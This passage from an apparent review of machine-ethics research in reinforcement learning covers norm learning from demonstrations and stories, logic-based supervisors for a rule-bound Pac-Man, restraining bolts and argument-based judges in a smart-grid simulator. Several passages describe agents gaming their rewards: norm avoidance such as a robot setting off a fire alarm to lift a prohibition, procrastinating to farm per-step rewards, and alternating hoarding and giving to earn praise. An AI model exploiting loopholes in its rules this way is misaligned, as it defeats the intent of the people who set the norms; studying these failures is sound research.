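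The demonstrators first disagreed in Delivery, a 16-by-16 grid. The agent has 50 steps, and the grid contains 12 places to deliver parcels, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues then varied the judge's preferred ratio of delivering, helping and cleaning, and in most runs the agent came close to that ratio after 25 comparisons. Agents broke more vases when the judge cared more about deliveries, because the delivery reward includes no penalty for breaking them.

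Another experiment used a malicious judge who always preferred the run with more broken vases. When the agent had only the two learned rewards, it still broke fewer vases over time. Both rewards penalise breaking a vase and their weights cannot be negative, so no weighting can reward breakage. Adding the delivery reward removes this protection, because a judge could then put nearly all the weight on deliveries. The same constraint also limits honest judges. If both demonstrators had pushed past people in doorways, an honest judge could not have removed the habit by reweighting the rewards learned from them.

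Here too, programs rather than people provided the demonstrations and judgements. To imitate human inconsistency, Peschl and colleagues replaced some answers with random ones, and error rose sharply even at a noise level of 10 per cent. Performance also dropped when they trained a new agent on the finished reward functions, which suggests that the functions had not captured the norms independently of the policies they were learned with.

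### Norms from stories

Stories describe proper and improper conduct without anyone having to demonstrate it in the agent's world. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed them as a source of values in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016). Their system, Quixote, uses a graph of the normal order of events, compiled from stories written by members of the public. Innovation Toronto's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* explains that Quixote turns this graph into a reward for acting like the protagonist.

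*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) trained a language model on the children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The model learned to classify descriptions of actions as normative or not. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used this classifier to guide agents in three small text worlds.

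In one task, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by violence or, more slowly, by persuasion. An agent trained only on the task reward learned to use violence. When Al Nahian and colleagues multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score, the agent almost always used persuasion. The same method failed in a post office task, where a clerk who helps a customer loses the reward for one of the forms waiting for a stamp. Helping earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by the classifier's score still gives zero. The researchers then left the reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank the available actions at each step. That agent helped people, but its task score fell to about 40 per cent of the highest observed.

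The classifier itself was unreliable. Members of the public had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set of descriptions the superhero mixed violent and peaceful acts. Averaged over the descriptions, the classifier rated annoying one's teammates as more normative than going north, with normative scores of 0.345 and 0.274 and non-normative scores of 0.218 and 0.310 respectively. It relied on language models from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may well do better. A better model would still be culturally limited, because Gallant is a model child by the standards of Western society when the comics appeared. *Learning Norms from Stories* suggests finding similar material for other cultures.

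### Typical behaviour and ethical behaviour

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, objected to the idea of learning ethics from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. Their simplest argument is that the people being observed may behave badly. In their ShopWorld, a trinket costs 30 and is worth 60, and a thief who gets caught loses 100. Buying the trinket gains 30. Stealing it gains 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught, so stealing gains more whenever p is below 0.3. A learner that watches shoppers steal for this reason will infer a reward that treats shoplifting as right.

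Even good examples do not reveal people's reasons, as with the couriers who avoided the courtyard. One person who calls a nurse and another who holds a patient's hand may be following the same norm. If the agent does something wrong, a learned reward contains no explicit rule that a person could find and correct. Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms in logic and letting the agent maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy them.

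Wu and Lin replied that people in their data pursue many different goals, so biases unrelated to ethics should cancel out. This works for habits that vary with the goal, but not for habits that most people share whatever their goal, such as driving slightly over the speed limit.

Arnold and colleagues also pointed out that some norms depend on past events, which a Markov state may not record. If the state contains only a robot's position and what it is holding, no reward for states and actions can distinguish a customer who has paid for a trinket from a thief. Wu and Lin's answer was to keep updating the human data, so that penalties disappear when a norm does. This handles norms that change over the years, but not norms that depend on past events missing from the state.

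A designer could remedy this by recording the payment in the state. But Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that a designer who knows which parts of the past to record practically knows the norm already. They tested inverse reinforcement learning on a care robot that should give care if and only if the person's latest signal was consent. In each of 500 trials, the robot chose wrongly in 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

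This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The state recorded whether the robot had given care one step earlier, so the robot could follow the norm without any further memory by repeating its last action until a new signal arrived. But the learned reward depended only on the state, and the robot's actions had no effect on the person's signals. Under such a reward the same action is best in every state, which would explain the error rate of around half. A reward that depended on both state and action could have represented the norm. The shop example still supports the general point about history.

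*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert) makes a learned reward easier to examine by comparing the rewards for an original run and an altered one. If the only change is a broken vase and the reward drops, the reward evidently depends on the vase. The comparison gives an inspector evidence about the reward, but the inspector still has no rule to edit.

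Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, extract explicit rules from demonstrations instead. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the learner records that action as obligatory. If they differ, it records the actions they took as permitted and all others as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, an agent restricted by these rules learned to fetch a basket without any violations, whereas an ordinary Q-learner on the full shopping task could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training. The result holds for a world where actions always have their intended effect.

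The agent had obligations in 278 of the 349 squares it had to consider, and nearly all of them must have been obligations to walk in a particular direction. Scheutz and Little concede that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one for the task. Their method makes the agent's rules visible, but these rules are largely habits. By comparing whole shopping trips, they also obtained more general rules, such as an obligation to pay at some point, which look much more like norms. Even then, Arnold and Scheutz warn in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that an agent can learn a norm and miss its spirit.

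### Learning the values of a group

More recent work separates what a value means from how much people care about it. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a given list of values and two kinds of comparison between runs: which run fits a particular value better, and which run a given person prefers overall. Suppose two commuters agree that one route is safer and the other is faster, but choose differently. The algorithm uses the first kind of comparison to learn a shared reward for each value, here safety and speed, and the second to learn how much weight people give each value. It groups people with similar weights and learns one policy per group. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies related techniques to individual agents.

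This method assigns each weight to a named value, whereas MORAL assigns it to a demonstrator, whose reward may mix helpfulness with any number of habits. An inspector can therefore see, for example, that one group puts safety far above speed. Minorities also keep their own policy, which ethics shaping would have overridden. However, somebody still has to choose the values, and the evaluation so far uses synthetic environments. The method also produces several policies without determining which one a car should follow when its passengers belong to different groups.

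## Rules and demonstrations in a Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts

Two research groups made Pac-Man agents follow the same rule, which was not to eat ghosts. One group had its agent learn the rule from demonstrations, and the other wrote the rule in logic. Vishwanath and colleagues found that teams in this field rarely share a test environment like this, and mostly compare their agents with agents that have no ethics.

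### The game and the rule

In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Both groups used a version from the University of California, Berkeley, with 97 dots and two ghosts. Each dot earns 10 points, and eating the last one wins the game and earns another 500. The agent loses 1 point with every step and 500 points if it collides with a ghost, which also ends the game. When the agent eats one of the maze's two capsules, the ghosts become "scared" for a short time, and the agent can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze and becomes dangerous again.

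Without the rule against eating ghosts, Pac-Man can eat each ghost twice, once per capsule. The rule therefore lowers the highest possible score by 800 points, from about 2,170 to 1,370. Researchers call an agent under this rule "vegan". Nobody is harmed when Pac-Man eats a ghost, and the group that used logic concedes that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms. The game can still test whether an agent keeps to a rule that lowers its score, whatever the rule's content.

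### Learning the rule from demonstrations

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) trained two policies in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. The first, the reward policy, used Q-learning to learn from the ordinary game score and averaged 1,676 points over 100 games.

The second, the constraint policy, started from 100 demonstrations of games in which the player avoided eating ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator's reward was a weighted sum of four events, and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights. They then rescaled the weights to about the same overall size as the game's own rewards, which gives roughly these values:

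| Event | Game's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 3 |
| Winning | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −225 |

A policy trained on the learned reward averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

The demonstrations came from a program that Noothigattu and colleagues had trained with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then made it choose a random action 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The agent therefore recovered a rule that the researchers had already written, as in Wu and Lin's experiments. The researchers had also listed "eating a ghost" among the four events, so the learner did not have to discover that this event might matter.

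### Choosing between the policies

The constraint policy can play the game alone, but Noothigattu and colleagues combined it with the reward policy for two reasons. Human demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at scoring points, and their demonstrations may not cover every situation. A third component, the orchestrator, decides which policy makes each move.

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to find out which one pays best while playing them. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each choice, and the best machine depends on it. Here the machines are the two policies, and the information is Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost.

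For each policy, the bandit keeps an estimate of how the payoff depends on that distance, and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. At each step it draws one plausible estimate at random for each policy, uses the policy with the higher predicted payoff, and updates that policy's estimate from the result. This technique is called Thompson sampling. The estimate for a policy that the bandit has seldom tried is very uncertain, so the bandit will sometimes draw a high value for that policy and try it again.

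The payoff for a move is

λ ( r_C + γV_C(s′) ) + (1 − λ) ( r_R + γV_R(s′) ),

where r_C is the learned reward, r_R is the game's reward, and V_C and V_R are the values of the next state under the constraint policy and the reward policy. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the orchestrator always uses the reward policy, and at 1 it always uses the constraint policy.

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each of many values of λ and tested it on another 100. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. The learned rewards may explain why the change is so abrupt. The immediate reward for eating a ghost is 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which becomes negative once λ exceeds about 0.18. The values of the next state also count, which could explain why the actual threshold is a little higher. The researchers found this threshold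 by trial and error, not by calculation as in the public civility game.

At moderate values of λ, the bandit learned to use the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then the reward policy again. Noothigattu and colleagues preferred combining policies to combining rewards because an observer can always see which policy is in control. However, the observer still can't see why a policy selects a particular move.

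Knoks and Slavkovik object that the constraint policy's reward mixes the intended moral penalty with ordinary rewards for playing well. They argue that because no reward measures only what is moral, there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral. The learned rewards support their description because they also include a penalty for losing the game, so raising λ changes more than the importance of sparing ghosts. But their objection is about how to classify the behaviour, and the agent follows the rule either way.

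### Writing the rule in logic

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues stated the rule explicitly. At each step, their normative supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves. It removes the moves that would violate a norm, and the trained agent's policy picks the best remaining move.

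The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. Suppose a norm prohibits the delivery robot from entering the courtyard. A rule called a defeater could lift the prohibition while a fire alarm is sounding, which would permit the robot to enter without obliging it to. Another rule could oblige it to enter when someone inside calls for help, and the designer would specify that this rule overrides the prohibition. The logic also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions.

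A norm against eating ghosts does not refer to directions of movement, so the supervisor also needs constitutive norms, which specify that one thing counts as another. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is in column 2, row 5. If Pac-Man moves north to row 4, the ghost could move onto the same square, so moving north counts as eating a ghost. A theorem prover called SPINdle combines this with the norm against eating ghosts and derives that moving north is forbidden. The supervisor then removes that move, even if the policy rated it highest. The supervisor is deliberately cautious and removes any move that could reasonably lead to a violation, even though the ghost might have gone the other way.

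### When every move violates a norm

In the vegan game, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but sometimes every move, including standing still, could lead to eating one. This can happen in a corridor with a scared ghost close by on each side, or in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues argue that these are the only such positions, because two ghosts cannot block three or more open directions.

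The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it temporarily assumes that Pac-Man is obliged to make that move, runs the theorem prover again, and calculates

score = rules applied − rules defeated.

It allows the moves with the highest score, and the policy breaks any ties. Neufeld and colleagues based this on a principle from Mīmāṃsā, an ancient Indian school of philosophy, that when norms conflict, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

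This score ignores how serious a violation is, unlike the ranked norms in the MoralityGym benchmark. A move that violates one norm against killing could score better than one that violates two norms of politeness. The score also depends on how the designer wrote the norms, since splitting one norm into two rules makes it count twice. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with a different reasoner, in which a weak constraint is a rule that the solution may break for a penalty. A designer could therefore attach higher penalties to more serious violations.

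A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises only when someone violates another duty. In a well-known example by James Forrester, Smith must not murder Jones, but if Smith does murder Jones, he must do it gently. In simpler deontic logics, a duty to murder gently implies a duty to murder, which contradicts the first norm.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a "passive vegan" Pac-Man, which must not eat ghosts but must stand still if it does eat one. In one recorded position, a scared ghost was directly to the east and another was around a corner to the northwest. Going west, going east and stopping all violated the norm against eating ghosts. Going west or east also violated the duty to stand still, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

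### Results for the variants

Neufeld and colleagues used two trained policies. The "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones. The "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ghosts. The main tests lasted 1,000 games each.

| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
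| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Vegan until the first violation | Hungry | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.097 |
| Vegan, never enter a capsule's square | Hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, never enter the area around a capsule | Hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 |

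The tests with the hungry policy are the most informative, because the safe policy rarely ate ghosts even without the norm. With the vegan norm, the hungry policy ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, down from about 1,740. The average score fell by about 400 points, and Pac-Man won almost exactly as often.

Noothigattu and colleagues' constraint policy also scored about 400 points less than their reward policy, and it ate ghosts at a similar rate. But its 0.03 ghosts per game is only three ghosts in 100 games, which is too few to show that one method complies better than the other. The supervisor's results illustrate the problem, since a hungry vegan Pac-Man ate no ghosts in the first 100-game test in 2021. The comparison also leaves out the orchestrator, because the figures of 0.03 ghosts and 1,269 points come from the constraint policy playing alone.

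A clearer difference is how easily a designer can change the rule. Neufeld and colleagues created the vegetarian variant by deleting the norm that protected orange ghosts, without retraining the agent. The other method would have required new demonstrations, separate features for blue and orange ghosts, and new training.

The supervisor also records violations, and these records exposed a gap in the norms. In an early test, the vegetarian Pac-Man and a blue ghost moved onto a capsule's square at the same time. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so the norm against eating it did not apply. The capsule then made the ghost scared, and Pac-Man ate it. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering such squares when a ghost is near, and there were no violations in the next 100 games. In the 1,000-game tests, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without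 the extra norm.

In another variant, the first violation lifted the prohibition for the rest of the game. Pac-Man violated the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the permission let the agent collect more points from ghosts, which taught it to enter positions where it could not avoid eating one. This is plausible, but the increase from 43 violations to 55 could also be due to chance.

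### Why a filter cannot plan ahead

The supervisor checks one move at a time. It lets Pac-Man eat a capsule in a corridor between two ghosts, because eating a capsule does not violate the norm. On the next step, both ghosts are scared and every move violates the norm.

Neufeld and colleagues tried to stop Pac-Man from eating ghosts by forbidding it to enter the capsules' squares. Pac-Man can win without capsules, but under this rule it won only 13.9 per cent of its games. One reason was that ghosts could trap it beside a capsule, because the supervisor blocked it from escaping across the forbidden square. A wider ban on the areas around the capsules made winning impossible, because those areas also contain dots, which Pac-Man must eat to win.

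The other reason was that the policy had been trained without the filter. Suppose the policy assigns a value of 100 to going north over a capsule and 80 to turning back. With a discount factor of 0.9, it assigns standing still a value of −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, calculated as if Pac-Man could go north on the next step. The filter removes the move north, so Pac-Man stands still. The values are the same on the next step, so it stands still again, possibly until a ghost catches it. An agent trained with the norm in force would have learned to turn back.

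### From filtering to learning

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training. The agent learns to comply with the norms as a second objective alongside its score. One version uses the same kind of weighted sum as the public civility game. An agent given a more complicated set of norms, which require Pac-Man to be "benevolent", learns the same behaviour as the vegan Pac-Man. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a technique called violation counting. But training takes a lot of computation because a theorem prover runs every time the agent enters a new state, and the method does not handle norms that extend over time, such as a duty to deliver a parcel before sunset.

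In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni dealt with such norms using linear temporal logic, which other researchers had already used to train safe agents. Formulas in this logic describe sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a formula could require that a customer who has picked up a trinket always stays in the shop until the trinket is paid for.

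A restraining bolt trains an agent on formulas like this. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues invented the technique and named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each norm as a formula, and the bolt converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur and so tracks the history the agent needs to remember. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's own lets ordinary Q-learning handle rewards that depend on the past. This solves the earlier problem of telling a paying customer from a thief.

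The original restraining bolt rewards the agent for satisfying a formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that with conditional norms this can encourage the agent to prolong the episode. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" at every step it spends away from trees, so it gains more reward the longer the episode lasts.

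Their example is a merchant who earns 50 for extracting ore or wood and 100 for selling each at a market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant receives a reward r for every step without a violation. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack and can choose between three policies:

- Obey the norm: fight off the bandits, extract only the ore and sell it.
- Disobey it: do the same, but also cut and sell the wood.
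- Procrastinate: make 15 futile attempts to escape from the bandits, then lose 50.

With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying beats disobeying only if r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.1. But an agent that procrastinates collects r for five more steps than one that obeys, so obeying beats procrastinating only if r is below 60. No value of r therefore makes obeying better than both disobeying and procrastinating.

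Neufeld and colleagues' version penalises violations instead. Procrastinating then earns nothing, and in this example any penalty above 103.1 makes obeying the best policy. This resembles the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson's analysis of obligation, on which "you ought to do A" means that failing to do A necessarily brings about a violation or sanction. Neufeld and colleagues report that their version can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and deadlines. Unlike the supervisor, it does not block forbidden actions, so the agent will still cut the wood if the penalty is too small.

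### Pinocchio and his conscience

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines explicit reasoning with learning in a system called π-NoCCHIO. In the analogy, Pinocchio is the reinforcement learning agent, which pursues its own reward. Jiminy Cricket, the puppet's conscience, is a group of advisers that represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. The system builds on Neufeld's work and on an earlier design that used argumentation to compute rewards.

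The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For instance, a norm against speeding might not apply to a taxi taking a passenger to hospital, but an icy road could be a reason to apply it after all. The agent then learns from the advisers' judgements. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data, so that nobody has to write them all by hand. This brings back some of the convenience of learning from examples and produces reasons that people can read.

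Alcaraz also studies what he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits the conditions under which a norm stops applying. He compares it to reward hacking, where an agent finds an unintended way to get a high reward. If the delivery robot may enter the courtyard while a fire alarm is sounding, it could learn to set off the alarm. It would never violate the norm, so neither a filter nor a penalty for violations would stop it. A designer could forbid the robot to set off alarms, but would have to anticipate this before the robot learned to do it. Alcaraz proposes and tests several ways to reduce norm avoidance.

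## Judging agents that set the reward in a simulated electricity grid

Rémy Chaput and his colleagues in France used written rules to calculate the reward, so their agents can break a rule but receive a lower reward when they do. The Pac-Man supervisor, by contrast, used written norms to remove moves from the agent's options. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021), Chaput, Duval and colleagues gave the rules to separate programs called judging agents. The learning agents manage electricity for buildings, which is closer to a real application than fetching milk or playing Pac-Man.

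### The buildings and their choices

Each learning agent controls one building. The small version of the simulation has 20 households, five offices and a school, and the medium version has about four times as many households and offices. A local hydroelectric plant supplies energy that all the buildings share. Each building also has a battery and produces a little energy of its own, for instance from solar panels. The buildings can trade with the national grid, but its electricity pollutes more. The buildings' hourly energy needs come from real consumption data, and there is usually not enough local energy for everyone.

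At each step an agent observes 11 numbers between 0 and 1, including the hour, the energy available locally, the charge in its battery and its current comfort. Its action is six more numbers, which set how much energy to consume from the local grid, consume from the battery, store, give to other buildings, buy from the national grid and sell to it.

Chaput and colleagues chose four moral values. An agent should meet its building's needs (security of supply), avoid paying too much (affordability), help keep comfort equal across the buildings (inclusiveness) and limit trade with the national grid (environmental sustainability). When local energy runs short, a household can go cold, buy polluting electricity or take a larger share of the energy its neighbours need, so it cannot fully satisfy all four. Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas released the simulator as open-source software in *Ethical Smart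 Grid* (2023).

### From a rule to a reward

Each judging agent represents one value. The first kind, called LAJIMA, applies logical rules to the six parts of an action and labels each part moral, immoral or neutral. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a judge for environmental sustainability. Buying at most 100 watt-hours from the national grid supports that value, and buying more defeats it. A household can buy up to 2,500 watt-hours, so an agent that sets "buy" to 0.02 buys 50 watt-hours, which the judge labels moral. Setting it to 0.36 buys 900 watt-hours, which the judge labels immoral.

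The judge then turns its labels into a score:

score = moral labels / (moral labels + immoral labels),

or 0.5 if every label is neutral. Suppose, for brevity, that an action has three parts and there are two judges. The first judge labels the parts moral, neutral and neutral, which gives 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. The second labels them immoral, immoral and moral, which gives 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3. The learning agent receives the average, 2/3, as its reward.

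These labels don't distinguish buying 101 watt-hours from buying 2,500, so an agent that cuts its purchases from 2,500 to 200 gets no sign that it is improving. A formula based on the quantity bought would reward even small reductions.

### Learning with continuous numbers

The Q-table described at the start needs a row for every state and a column for every action. Even if each number could take only ten values, the 11 observations would give 100 billion states and the six action settings would give a million actions. If the numbers were not rounded, an agent would almost never see the same state twice and could not learn from repetition.

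*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) solves this with self-organising maps. A self-organising map is a small grid of artificial neurons, each of which stores a typical example of the data. When a new observation arrives, the map finds the neuron whose example is closest and moves that example slightly towards the observation. The examples of neighbouring neurons move too, but less. Over time the examples spread out over the situations that occur.

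The Q-SOM algorithm uses one map of 144 neurons for observations and another of nine neurons for actions, so the Q-table needs only 144 × 9 = 1,296 entries. The agent finds the nearest observation neuron, looks up its row in the table and picks one of the nine actions, favouring those with higher Q-values. It then changes the action's six settings slightly at random. For example, if the chosen action sets "buy" to 0.30 and the random change makes it 0.34, the action neuron's "buy" setting moves towards 0.34 when the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is higher than the Q-value in the table. The agent therefore learns which of its nine actions to use and improves the actions themselves.

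Learning rates in such maps usually shrink until the map stops changing. Chaput and colleagues kept the rates constant so that agents could respond if society's moral standards changed. A variant, Q-DSOM, uses dynamic maps, in which a neuron moves further when new data differ more from its example.

### Tests with a changing formula

*Learning behaviours*, another chapter of the thesis, compares these algorithms with two established ones. DDPG uses neural networks to choose continuous actions, and MADDPG extends it by sharing data between agents during training. Formulas set the rewards, with no judges. In the hardest test, the reward covered only over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps, then added equality of comfort, and after 6,000 steps added the agent's own comfort.

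The table shows average scores over ten runs, using needs that vary through the year.

| Algorithm | Equality, small grid | Over-consumption, small grid | Changing reward, small grid | Changing reward, medium grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-SOM | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Q-DSOM | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| DDPG | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| MADDPG | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Q-SOM did best in most settings, but DDPG matched it on over-consumption in three of the four combinations of grid size and consumption data. The comparison is reasonably fair, because Chaput tuned all four algorithms on the changing reward. Surprisingly, the dynamic maps did worse than ordinary ones even when the reward changed.

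A high score does not necessarily mean that the agents behaved ethically. The equality score is perfect when everyone is equally uncomfortable, and an agent can avoid over-consumption by consuming nothing. An average over a whole run also does not show how quickly agents recovered after each change.

### Arguments that defeat one another

Logical rules with many exceptions become hard to manage. *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with arguments. Each judge has a graph of arguments about the moral value it represents. Some arguments count for the agent's conduct, some count against it and others are neutral. An arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. Alcaraz later drew on *AJAR*'s design for π-NoCCHIO.

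Consider a small graph, adapted from one in the thesis:

- A, in favour: the agent did not consume too much.
- B, against: the agent consumed more than the average.
- C, neutral: the agent had been short of energy for several steps.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The judge first discards arguments that are false in the current situation. It then accepts every argument that nothing attacks, removes the arguments those attack, and repeats with what is left. The accepted arguments form a set called the grounded extension. There is always exactly one, so the judge never has to choose between rival sets of arguments. Here A applies unless another argument defeats it. The reward is the number of surviving arguments in favour divided by the total number of surviving arguments for and against.

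| Situation | Arguments that apply | Arguments that survive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumed no more than average | A | A | 1/1 = 1 |
| Consumed more than average | A, B | B | 0/1 = 0 |
| Consumed more after a shortage | A, B, C | A, C | 1/1 = 1 |

In the last row, C defeats B and so defends A, which means the agent had a good excuse. An agent could abuse this excuse by going without energy for several steps and then consuming heavily, which is similar to the norm avoidance that Alcaraz studied later.

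Designers can block such tricks by adding arguments. In an invented example from the thesis, an agent hoards energy at one step and gives it away at the next to earn praise for generosity. The designer might not understand why the rewards alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, but the list of active arguments would show "stored too much" followed by "gave a lot". The designer could then add "hoarded at the previous step" as an argument that attacks the praise for giving.

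The simple ratio is also flawed because, with no arguments against, it gives 1 whether there are three arguments in favour or four. The thesis tests several alternatives. One starts at 0.5 and moves towards 1 with each surviving argument in favour and towards 0 with each one against. If the graph contains four possible arguments in favour, three of them give 0.875 and all four give 1.

The judges' scores also have to be combined into a single reward. Averaging them lets success on one value compensate for failure on another. Using the lowest score prevents this, but if one judge's graph is badly designed and never gives more than 0.2, the agent may learn nothing about the other values. As a compromise, Chaput selects one score at random, with a probability proportional to its distance from 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of selecting the lowest is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1)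 = 0.75.

### Switching judges on and off

To test whether agents could adapt to new moral demands, Chaput started some runs with only the affordability judge, then added the environmental judge at step 2,000, the inclusiveness judge at step 4,000 and the supply judge at step 6,000. Other runs started with all four judges, and Chaput removed one at each of the same steps, leaving only the affordability judge.

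With AJAR's judges, final average rewards exceeded 0.9 in every configuration, whichever method turned arguments into scores and combined them. With the logical judges, agents trained on a single value scored nearly 1 for affordability or supply but only about 0.5 for inclusiveness. A score of 0.5 is weak evidence of learning, because a logical judge also gives 0.5 when none of its rules applies.

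The runs that added judges are better evidence of adaptation than the runs that removed them, because affordability alone was easy to learn. No judge in either kind of run reversed an earlier demand, for instance by praising purchases it had previously condemned. Chaput did not compare the algorithms with DDPG or MADDPG here, because he wanted to know whether agents could learn from symbolic judges at all. The results are encouraging on that question.

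### Asking the user about a dilemma

Combining the scores into one reward settles every conflict between values in advance. Suppose a household has three options, with these scores for well-being and the environment:

| Option | Well-being | Environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only local energy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Buy a little from the national grid | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Buy a lot from the national grid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

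An agent trained on the average score uses only local energy, and the residents may never know there was a choice. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023), in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, therefore keep the scores separate and let the user decide. Some multi-objective methods ask users for numerical weights, but they avoid this because users can find it hard to predict how an agent will behave under a given set of weights.

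The agent first explores with five sets of weights, one balanced and four that each favour a different moral value. This gives it a variety of actions and a Q-value for each moral value. Residents would find a raw Q-value hard to interpret, so the program divides it by the Q-value the action would have if every reward had been the maximum. A Q-value of 6 is 86 per cent of the highest possible Q-value if the highest is 7, but only 55 per cent if it is 11.

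The user sets a minimum percentage for each value. If at least one action meets all the minimums, the agent acts without asking. Otherwise the situation is a dilemma. In the example, a user who requires 0.7 for well-being and 0.5 for the environment faces a dilemma. If the user lowers the well-being requirement to 0.6, the agent can buy a little. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, the thesis chapter on this method, explains why the thresholds are necessary. Under an earlier definition, a situation was a dilemma whenever no action was at least as good as the others on every value, and this was true of every situation in the first experiments.

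When a dilemma arises, the user picks an action and sets a range for each of the 11 observations to define when that choice should apply. A resident might choose to buy a lot between six and ten in the evening when the battery is nearly empty. The agent then repeats that action whenever it faces a dilemma within those ranges. Chaput had first tried to group dilemmas automatically by the neurons they activated, but this produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, too many to ask a person about.

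When the user defined the contexts in which each choice would apply, they had to answer only 42 questions in 10,000 steps, mostly near the beginning. The program also reduced the 45 actions to between two and seven per dilemma, four on average, by removing Pareto-dominated actions and near-duplicates. But the user was one of the researchers, and the number of questions depends on how broadly the user defines each context. Someone who set every range to its maximum would answer once and get the same action in every later dilemma. A study with ordinary residents would have to check whether they still agreed with their earlier choices when the agent repeated them.

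The agents also had trouble finding environmentally good actions. Chaput and colleagues tested 20 random sets of weights, and all scored around 0.2 for the environment. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier AJAR results, because the average of four judges cannot exceed 0.8 if one of them gives 0.2. The later experiment used a different training procedure, which may explain the gap. A user who cared strongly about the environment would have had few good options.

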